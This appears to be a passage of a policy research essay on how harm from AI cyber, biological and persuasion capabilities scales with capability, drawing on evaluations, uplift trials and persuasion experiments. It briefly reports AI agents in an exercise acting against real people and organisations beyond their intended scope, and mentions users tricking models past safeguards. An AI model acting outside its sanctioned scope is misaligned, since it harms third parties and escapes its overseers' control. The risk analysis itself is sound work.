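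UK AISI and CAISI compared models on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The test awards partial credit for each stage between triggering a flaw and running the attacker's own code. The strongest US models scored 76% and Kimi K3 scored 32%. The US models completed full exploits in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 completed none. The zero is more useful to a security officer judging whether criminals could use Kimi K3 to write such an exploit unaided, while the 32% is more useful for deciding how soon to prepare for its successors.

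The reply to Schaeffer's argument is weaker where partial success is valuable in itself. A spy may want only to read one mailbox. One of the nine attack scenarios that Anterola and colleagues consider concerns initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access to others, and so need to complete only the early steps of an attack. Harm that requires few steps begins at lower capability than harm that requires many, so total harm across many kinds of crime rises more gradually than harm from any single kind.

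### Attacks that did not wait for a complete chain

Attackers were using AI systems in real intrusions before any model could finish the range. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic had published. In early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in one month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's model to do 80 to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Both accounts come from the company whose product the attackers used, and outsiders have little means of checking the percentages.

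In both cases people filled the gaps, which can greatly raise the chance of success. A system that completes 90% of steps finishes a 32-step chain 3% of the time on its own. If a person can fix four out of five failed steps, the success rate per step rises to 98%, and the pair finishes 52% of the time. That person needs far less skill than someone working alone.

Fully autonomous intrusion may well have a sharp capability threshold on a given network, but AI-assisted intrusion causes harm at lower capabilities, and where that harm begins depends on the attacker's skill. A novice needs a model that rarely fails, while an expert can profit from one that handles only the tedious steps. Adding up the harm from all these attackers gives a more gradual rise, and the early part can serve as a warning. This weakens the first premise of the argument that sharp harms come without warning, which is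 that harm stays near zero until AI systems reach a certain capability.

As long as a person has to supervise, the number of intrusions depends on the number of people with some skill. An autonomous system that needs no human help can run as many attacks as its owner can pay for. It can also attack where nobody intended it to, as happened in 2026 when agents in an AISI exercise acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

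### A line at the first completion

Anterola and colleagues propose several lines for AI developers. At the lowest, a model would need stronger safeguards once its rate of full completions on The Last Ones is distinguishable from zero. The test would use 100 million tokens, a fixed software setup and a number of attempts that the testers announce in advance. They chose a yes-or-no line because no model from before 2026 had finished the range, so the first completion marks a real change. A cutoff such as 5% would also invite arguments about why it is not 4% or 10%.

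To keep the result from depending on one lucky run, they apply the rule to the lower end of a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard calculation of the range of true rates that fit a small number of trials. This does not work, because the lower end rises above zero after a single completion. With one success in ten, it is about 0.25%. The rule is therefore the same as checking whether the model ever finished, and Kimi K3 crosses the line because of one run.

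Chance affects the result in the other direction too. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts, and one with a rate of 20% has an 11% chance of never finishing. More attempts would fix this cheaply. With sixty attempts, the 5% model would have about a 95% chance of finishing at least once, and the tokens would cost around $5,000 at $85 per attempt.

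The token budget is a harder problem. Anterola and colleagues report that success grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget, with gains of up to 59% between 10 and 100 million tokens and no sign of levelling off. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts the minimum for finishing The Last Ones at 30 million tokens. It also explains that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the tokens an agent needs grow with the time the task takes a person, from millions for an hour of human work to billions for a week.

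Whether a model crosses the line depends on the token budget as well as the model. If Anterola and colleagues had set the budget at 10 million tokens, Mythos Preview would have stayed below the line in April. At a billion tokens, Opus 4.6 might have crossed it in February, though nobody has published such a test. They make the budget part of the rule because a model with no completions at 100 million tokens might finish with more. A fixed budget makes results comparable between companies, but criminals can spend more. At $85 per 100 million tokens, a billion cost about $850, which is little to someone who hopes for a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars.

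A token budget based on what an attacker could reasonably spend would make the line more meaningful, and it would have to rise as tokens get cheaper. An older model could then cross the line unchanged. This is awkward for a developer that has already released the model, but it reflects a real increase in what attackers can do with it.

A yes-or-no threshold, such as the first completion of every step, also gives no warning that models are approaching it. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds to be quantitative "so that we know when we are approaching them". Rather than relying on capability tests alone, they propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives. The average number of steps completed gives some warning, and Anterola and colleagues list step completion as their main indicator of cyber capability. By July, however, the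 best models were averaging 28.5 of 32 steps, which leaves little room for this measure to register further progress. That progress would have to be tracked with Anterola and colleagues' higher thresholds, which cover finding flaws autonomously and intruding into hardened targets.

### How much warning there was

AISI's estimate of the pace of progress has risen quickly. Like METR, the institute tracks the length of task that models can complete, but on a collection of narrow cyber problems and at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculates from METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends, and in May the institute could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a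 faster trend.

On a harm curve with a steepness of 2, harm takes almost 14 months to rise from 1% to 10% of its maximum at the November estimate of an 8-month doubling time, and about 8 months at the February estimate of 4.7 months. Someone who planned on the November estimate would have lost nearly six months of expected warning by February. The doubling time also depends on the token budget. AISI used 2.5 million tokens per task to keep models comparable over time, but for models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million. A speed-up of that size would cut the February doubling time to about three months and the warning to about five.

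The estimates are least certain for the strongest models. Only six tasks in the collection take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the collection cannot measure the limit of its ability. The February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever earlier model was left out, so no single odd result explains the pace.

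OpenAI's ratings are a second record of the interval. According to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*, chief executive Sam Altman announced the first model rated "High" for cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. High is the level below "Critical" in the company's safety framework. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) confirms 7 August as the date when OpenAI stated that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. Its *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's release two days later with strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions.

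The step from High to possibly Critical took six months, and the final decision another 25 days. These dates mark when the company judged its models, and the underlying ability may have arrived somewhat earlier. Still, 25 days was enough for some responses. Before the final rating, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*. It also planned outside testing and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a group of testers. A developer can act in weeks because it controls access to its own model, but a hospital that has to replace old software cannot move that fast.

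For everyone else, the relevant period is closer to Toner's adaptation buffer. AISI calculated that the best open-weight models of mid-2026, which anyone can download and modify, matched closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further on one measure, finishing The Last Ones once. Moonshot released it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to finish. By average steps completed, Kimi K3 was closer to Opus 4.6, which was about five months old.

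Partial progress gave some warning of the first completion, but it was hard to predict a date from it. Average steps rose from 11 to 16 between November and February. At that rate, the average would have reached 32 near the end of 2026. The first completion came in April, with the average still at 22, because the best runs finish long before the average run does. The equal-steps arithmetic erred the other way, since by that calculation Opus 4.6 should already have finished about one run in five. Together, the two methods would have given a wide range that contained the actual date.

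The same arithmetic suggests that the steep part, the rise from 1% to 10% success, lasted about three months. The error rates per step that fit the averages fell from about 8% for Opus 4.5 to about 5% for Opus 4.6 and 2.4% for the first Mythos Preview. They halved roughly every three months, and the rise takes about one halving. Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and the steps are not exactly equal, as the arithmetic assumes, but AISI's faster estimates of the doubling time suggest a similar speed.

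Whether the warning was usable depended on who had it and when. AISI published its first range results, for seven models, in March 2026, weeks before Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. The release of Kimi K3's weights was planned for late July, a little over four months after that publication and less than four months after the first completion. Neither interval is long enough for a response that takes six months. Someone who knew in November 2025 that a model could get through 11 steps, and began work then, would have had about eight months.

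Tests of single skills had given earlier warning. No model could solve AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview solved 73% of them a year later. These results showed that the individual steps were becoming possible, but not when a model would combine them. Defenders willing to act without knowing that date had time to prepare.

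## Biological weapons: viability and spread as thresholds

A biological attack has two harm thresholds, viability and spread. The product must first be *viable*, meaning able to cause disease, or the attack makes nobody ill. If the infection cannot then *spread* from person to person well enough to sustain itself, it dies out after harming only the people the attack reaches directly and some of their contacts. Health officials have to work out in advance where harm would begin, because a failed attempt to produce a pathogen in private leaves them nothing to count, whereas a failed network intrusion may still set off an alarm.

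In the formula for expected harm, E[H] = N × P × h, viability affects P, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and spread affects h, the harm from each success. An AI system that helps someone copy a known pathogen raises P but does not change how well the pathogen spreads. A system that helps experts design a more dangerous pathogen could raise h as well.

### Viability

Producing and delivering a viable pathogen requires every step in a chain to succeed. Anterola and colleagues divide the process into six stages, from choosing an agent to evading detection. At the planning stage, the main obstacle is information, which a language model can supply. At later stages, it is mostly materials, hands-on skill or checks by suppliers and governments.

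This mixture limits what better information can achieve. Suppose an attack has two stages that depend on knowledge and two that depend on skilled hands, and a novice has a 10% chance of success at each. The chance of completing all four is 1 in 10,000. If an AI system raises the chance at both knowledge stages to 90%, the overall chance grows 81-fold, to 0.81%. No further improvement in knowledge can raise it past 1% while the hands-on stages stay at 10% each. But if later systems also raise those two stages to 30%, the overall chance rises to about 7%.

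Anterola and colleagues consider the physical barriers real at present, but they expect them to weaken and warn against relying on them for long. Some stages have alternative routes, so an attacker who fails by one may succeed by another. Design software and laboratory automation are also turning some of the manual work into work that a computer can do.

### Spread

Epidemiologists measure spread with the *reproduction number* R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. One case leads on average to R further cases, those lead to R², and so on. If R is below 1, the whole outbreak averages

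1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

cases. That is 2 cases at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99.

If R is above 1, the sum has no limit, and without any response the outbreak stops only when it runs short of people to infect. The share of the population infected by the end, z, then satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If a share z of the population becomes infected and each infected person makes R infectious contacts, the average person receives Rz such contacts during the epidemic. If contacts occur at random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz). This equals the share who escape infection, so 1 − z = e^(−Rz).

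The table gives the results for several values of R. Its last column assumes that each infection takes five days to pass on and that most of a large population is still susceptible.

| R | Outcome without any response | Time from 100 cases to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 cases on average | never |
| 0.9 | 10 cases on average | never |
| 0.99 | 100 cases on average | never |
| 1.1 | 18% of the population | 16 months |
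| 1.5 | 58% | under 4 months |
| 2 | 80% | 9 to 10 weeks |
| 3 | 94% | 6 weeks |

The share infected is near zero below R = 1 and roughly 2(R − 1) just above it, or about 2% at R = 1.01. The threshold is therefore a sudden change in slope, from zero to about 2, rather than a jump in the share infected.

For a health ministry, it makes little difference whether outbreak size rises continuously or jumps as R passes 1. In a country of 60 million, an outbreak that infects 2% of the population reaches 1.2 million people, while the average outbreak at R = 0.99 reaches 100. The Californian and New York laws start to count harm as catastrophic at 50 deaths. If the disease kills one in a hundred of those it infects, 5,000 infections are enough to cause that many deaths, which is fewer than one infection per ten thousand people.

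An outbreak can also die out by chance if the first few cases infect nobody. If contacts are random, as assumed above, a single case starts a large epidemic with probability z, so at R = 1.1 more than four in five single introductions die out. A natural outbreak may begin with one person, but a release that infected ten people at once would start a large epidemic about 86% of the time at the same R.

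### Which outbreaks give warning

Many natural pathogens pass from animals to people and then spread poorly. If one of them is adapting to humans, its outbreaks get larger before any becomes an epidemic. Officials can estimate R, the average number of people each patient infects, as 1 − 1/(average outbreak size). If the average outbreak grows from 2 cases to 5 and then to 10, R has risen from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.9. Officials can therefore detect the change while there are few patients and R is well below the epidemic threshold of 1.

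The estimate is rough because outbreak sizes vary more as R approaches 1. At R = 0.9, the average outbreak has 10 cases, but the standard deviation is 30. Even an average over 36 outbreaks would have a standard error of 5 cases, so officials would struggle to tell R = 0.8 from R = 0.93.

A pathogen released with R already at 2 has no history of small outbreaks in people. The first cluster doctors notice is already the start of the epidemic, leaving only the warning time in the last column of the table. Those nine or ten weeks are much shorter than the six-month response time assumed earlier. Any warning of more than a few weeks has to come before the release, from evidence about who could produce a viable pathogen.

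### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The best evidence on that comes from a randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet only and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, with no one teaching them, on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in.

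Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with many other effect sizes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few completions, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

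Pooling all five tasks gave a more sensitive estimate, in which access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI could therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, though the estimated probability that it helped was about 85%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended, which is a reason to treat the result as a hypothesis for the next trial.

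The pattern was clearer for progress within the tasks. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group reached 21 of them, all but the final completion of one core task. So AI helped people start and get further, but few more of them finished.

A 1.4-fold gain on each of three independent tasks would multiply to almost threefold on the full sequence. The statistical model puts the gain on the sequence at 1.3-fold, and the raw counts show none. More than half of the internet group completed one of the core tasks without AI, which left less room for improvement there. As with average steps on AISI's practice network, partial progress rose before the rate of full success did. If this pattern holds for better models, a warning would appear in the individual steps first.

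The trial left out parts of a real attack. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through to the end. But participants could use AI only during the sessions, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work to the model.

### Why novices did better on a screen

Models of the same generation helped novices far more when the task was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on questions relevant to biological security. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, gives the gain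 in accuracy as 4.16-fold among 57 novices.

Unaided models do better still. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports results on the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment. Three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%.

A common explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by doing the work. Tacit knowledge is also the basis for an objection to treating biological weapons as a sharp-threshold harm. Because people acquire manual skill through practice and at different speeds, they would not all gain it at once from a new model. On this view, the number of people able to produce a pathogen and the resulting harm should rise gradually as AI improves.

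A re-analysis of the trial weakens the explanation that poor manual skill was the obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the core task where the AI group had done worse. The original count suggested a problem with manual skill because 56 participants chose the right materials but only 12 finished. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 finished, a rate of 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

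Much of the failure therefore came from bad advice, which a better model can correct for every user at once. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. If all 60 participants who requested materials had made workable choices and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly were likely more able. Still, it shows how a software update could double the success rate without changing anyone's manual skill.

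Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) give a broader reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, drawing on about 60 years of laboratory experience between them and their colleagues. They argue that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. Neither reply shows that a novice could complete a real attack, and the trial's completion rate of about one in twenty is still the best measurement of how hard even a simplified version is.

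The number of capable people probably does grow gradually, as the objection holds, but recorded harm need not grow gradually with it. If the number of people who could produce a dangerous pathogen grows from 100 to 200 to 400 and none of them tries, recorded harm stays at zero. The objection also concerns novices, whereas trained biologists already have the manual skill, and a model that fills gaps in their knowledge may remove their last obstacle.

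No comparable trial with 2026 models has appeared. In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers explains why such studies lag. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. At the four-month doubling time used earlier, the length of task AI systems could handle would have doubled almost twice in between, although task length in software is a poor guide to how well they help novices in a laboratory.

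### What experts expect

Nobody can observe the harm curve for biological weapons directly, so researchers have asked people to estimate it. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% assuming AI had matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

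The forecast fivefold rise looks like a sharp threshold largely because of how the question was asked. Forecasters compared the risk if AI passed one test with the risk if it did not, so their answers could only show a jump. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists on that test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025.

Later estimates did not rise to 1.5%, as they should have if the forecasters had meant that figure literally. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists several months after o3's result and again got a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the event. The panel was different, which may explain part of the discrepancy. A simpler explanation is that people expected a model able to pass the test to be more useful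 to an attacker than o3 turned out to be.

Respondents to the same survey predicted the results of the laboratory trial before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core sequence without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists did worst, predicting 30% and 40%, and superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%. When 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median estimate of the risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

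Parry and colleagues then described three possible outcomes of a repeat trial and asked how each would change the risk:

| Novices with AI who complete the core tasks | Median yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

Every extra ten percentage points of successful novices adds between 0.2 and 0.25 points of risk. This relationship is almost linear, so the forecasters apparently see harm as graded when the question allows for it. However, it relates harm to novices' success, which could itself rise abruptly as models improve. The forecasters did not expect an abrupt rise. They predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise and overestimated how much AI would help in the laboratory, so their record gives little guidance on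 whether this prediction is too high or too low.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* makes a steeper estimate using historical cases and expert judgement. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a moderately complex virus and also gave attackers significant help with planning. It equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about two million deaths per epidemic. Its author stresses that all the forecasts are highly uncertain.

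### Why the record shows no gradient

Suppose the experts' larger figure is right and AI has raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. The chance of at least one such epidemic over the next ten years would then be 14%, compared with 3% at the old risk. In both cases, the most likely outcome is no such epidemic. To conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1.5%, officials would need about 200 years without one, with the risk constant throughout.

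Officials can project fraud losses from past trends, but they have no such trend for biological attacks. Anterola and colleagues face the same lack of data when they try to fill in their formula. For cyberattack, they could use recorded flaws, breach reports and completed runs on practice networks. For a sophisticated biological attack, N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P over the whole chain, and h is a hypothetical number of casualties. Experts can supply estimates, but no data exist to test them.

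Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a numerical line for biological risk because they have no biological evaluation comparable to The Last Ones, the test they used for cyberattack. That test covers a whole attack, outsiders have checked it, and models could not yet fully pass it. No biological evaluation has all three properties. Models have reached the ceiling on some knowledge tests, and the studies closest to a whole attack are companies' own trials, which outsiders cannot repeat.

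Setting a line would require experts to estimate how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage, and a simulation to combine those estimates with their uncertainty. The line might be a doubling of the chance of completing every stage, provided that the gain came from the stages that depend on materials and manual skill. Without this condition, a model could cross the line through its help with planning, which is already large but may barely change the chance of completing every stage. These estimates do not yet exist.

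### Safeguards without proof of danger

AI developers have had to decide on safeguards without such a threshold. Until early 2025 they could argue that models that did worse than experts on biology tests could not help an attacker much. That argument failed when models began to beat the experts, but the laboratory trial later showed that a good score did not prove a model was dangerous.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI began treating models as "High" in biological capability in July 2025. When it released GPT-5 the following month, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but applied the High safeguards as a precaution. Hindustan Times reports that Google also strengthened its precautions that year. According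 to Anterola and colleagues, however, Google judged in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the equivalent level.

The reasoning is that unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones, because they cause a model to refuse some legitimate scientific questions, whereas missing safeguards could contribute to an epidemic. Experts in the 2025 study estimated that if AI enabled half of all non-experts to produce a living virus, the yearly risk of an epidemic killing at least 100,000 people would be 1.25%, and that protective measures would reduce it to 0.4%. That reduction would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that models had reached this capability, the safeguards would still prevent at least 85 expected deaths a year.

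The trial suggests that the real benefit in 2025 was smaller, since only about 5% of novices managed even the simplified tasks. The estimated fall in risk also depends on more than a single developer protecting its own model. It combines protection against users who trick models into giving dangerous answers with a law requiring sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Experts thought that keeping the strongest models' weights private would help too, but that also depends on other developers.

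Precaution also shortens response time. According to METR's account of the trial, the filters against dangerous biological questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that starts work when a trial finds danger will be late. If a developer builds safeguards before it has proof of danger, the warning interval has to cover only the time needed to tighten them.

### Between two levels

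Anthropic's April 2026 safety framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, labeled CB-1 and CB-2 in the company's system cards. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns more capable attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert members, and damage far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

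Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic has treated its leading models since Claude Opus 4 as past CB-1, always as a precaution. In February 2026 it said the case for placing Claude Opus 4.6 below CB-2 was less clear. In April it placed Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 below CB-2. Each leading model of early 2026 was thus between the two levels, with no measured distance to either.

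Anthropic's own evidence shows how hard that distance is to measure. The company ran trials in which experts wrote plans with and without a model, and it treated a doubling of their scores as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4 raised scores 1.82-fold and Claude Opus 4.5 raised them 1.97-fold, while Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the rise toward 2 and the later dip mean little. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists the uplift for Claude Opus 4 as 2.53-fold, which would put the same model above the warning level, though the two figures may come from different trials.

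The levels are also difficult to apply as worded. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic acknowledged that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also said that, on a very literal reading of CB-2, many existing models already give significant help to people working on new weapons. It considers this a fault in the wording, which it expects to revise. Until then, the decision depends on judgement about what the threshold is meant to capture. For Mythos Preview, reviewers found no plan that had both a large gain from the model and a good chance of working.

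More trials would make the judgement firmer. METR proposes running them about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This schedule would suit models that a company keeps on its own servers, because the company can tighten safeguards after a bad result and the risk in the meantime may be tolerable. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so a trial that finds danger after release comes too late.

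## Persuasion and manipulation: harm that rises by degrees

Harm from AI persuasion should rise by degrees, because each person influenced is a small success in itself. Persuasion is therefore a good test of the argument that graded harms give ample warning.

### What the experiments measure

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes two ways researchers use the word "persuasion". Some apply it to any attempt to change what people believe or do, including manipulation. Others reserve it for rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can check and reject. The broad usage suits experiments better, because a model told to change someone's mind is likely to mix rational persuasion with manipulation.

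*Manipulation* bypasses a person's ability to reason instead of appealing to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats deception as a type of manipulation and excludes coercion, which takes away a person's options. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) contrasts an AI model that gives someone the facts they need to make a sound decision about their health with one that frightens them into a harmful decision.

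Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself, because it interferes with a person's judgement, and as doing further harm if the person then acts against their own interests. Other persuasion may do no harm. A chatbot persuades someone whether it talks a smoker into quitting or a pensioner into a bad investment. A curve of persuasive effect therefore shows harm only after someone decides which changes of mind are harmful.

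Experimenters usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. The effect is the difference, in percentage points, between the average rating of people who talked to a persuader and that of a control group who did not.

Such an average has no natural jump because people start at different distances from changing their decision, even if each person's decision may flip suddenly. Suppose 10,000 people have ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100, and everyone above 50 signs a petition. A conversation that raises each rating by one point adds 100 signatures, and a two-point rise adds 200. Signatures would jump only if a large group of people sat just below 50.

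### Reach, effect and duration

Suppose a campaign in a country of 10 million voters reaches 5% of them, or 500,000 people, and changes how 4% of those people plan to vote, or 20,000. If half of these changes last until election day, the campaign changes 10,000 votes. Doubling the number of people reached, the share persuaded, or the share of changes that last would double that total.

If a better AI system doubled all three inputs, the result would grow eightfold. In the worked model of steepness, that corresponds to n = 3, with a warning interval of 4.6 months if capability doubles every four months. So a harm made up entirely of small, separate successes can still grow too fast for a six-month response. The steepness of the curve depends on how many of the inputs AI improves, and by how much.

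### Larger models and better training

The largest study of AI's persuasive effect is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

The computing power used to train seventeen of the models varied more than 10,000-fold. Each tenfold increase added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 1.1 to 2.1). Earlier research on model size had used single written messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the persuasive effect of conversation increases more with model size than that of single messages. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% in one comparison and 52% in another.

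A slope of 1.6 points per tenfold increase in computing power is gentle. The stronger models in the study moved people by about 10 points, so doubling the computing power would increase the effect by roughly half a point, or 5%. If developers multiplied computing power by ten every year, the effect would take more than six years to double. The steepness is about 0.07, compared with 1 for the gentlest curve considered earlier, although that curve measured capability by task length rather than computing power.

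Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text, can affect persuasiveness more than size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be the same size. Based on the trend, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add 3.2 points. Among models that had received their developers' own post-training, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion.

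The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade most, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This raised the effect of open-weight models by 2.3 points. The effect of a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An actor with modest resources can therefore catch up with a leading company's earlier model, even if the largest models are restricted.

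None of these improvements produced a jump. The newer GPT-4o's effect was about 36% larger than the older one's (11.8 points against 8.6). In the example, the same proportional increase would raise the number of voters moved from 10,000 to 13,600.

Instructing models to pack their arguments with facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply instructing them to be persuasive, and worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. But the instruction to use facts also made claims less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction, 62% of them accurate, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, 78% of them accurate. False claims per conversation therefore rose from about two to more than nine. If false claims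 count as the harm, that harm can grow several times faster than persuasion.

### Debate champions and professional canvassers

Early language models were, on average, no more persuasive than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether later models could persuade better than experts. Across four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations with an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and their control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

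| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics they expected to argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and practised against the AI system that had beaten them. They could reread their old conversations and see what the system would have written at any point. Their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be due to chance, and AI still led by 4.1 points.

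AI systems and coached debaters persuaded equally well when Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without those limits, the AI systems had been more persuasive. They had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written about 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

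That points to a limit on further gains. Across the groups in these experiments, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so tripling the claims added about four points whether a persuader started from 12 or from 37. An AI system that tripled its output again would send more than 5,000 words in a typical six-turn conversation, which few people would read in full.

In the fourth experiment, which measured an action, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Talking to the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

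The threefold difference is imprecise, since the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Forethought), Linch (2026) objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may not resemble decisions about real donations. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI system's nor the canvassers' earlier persuasion had any detectable effect on what they gave.

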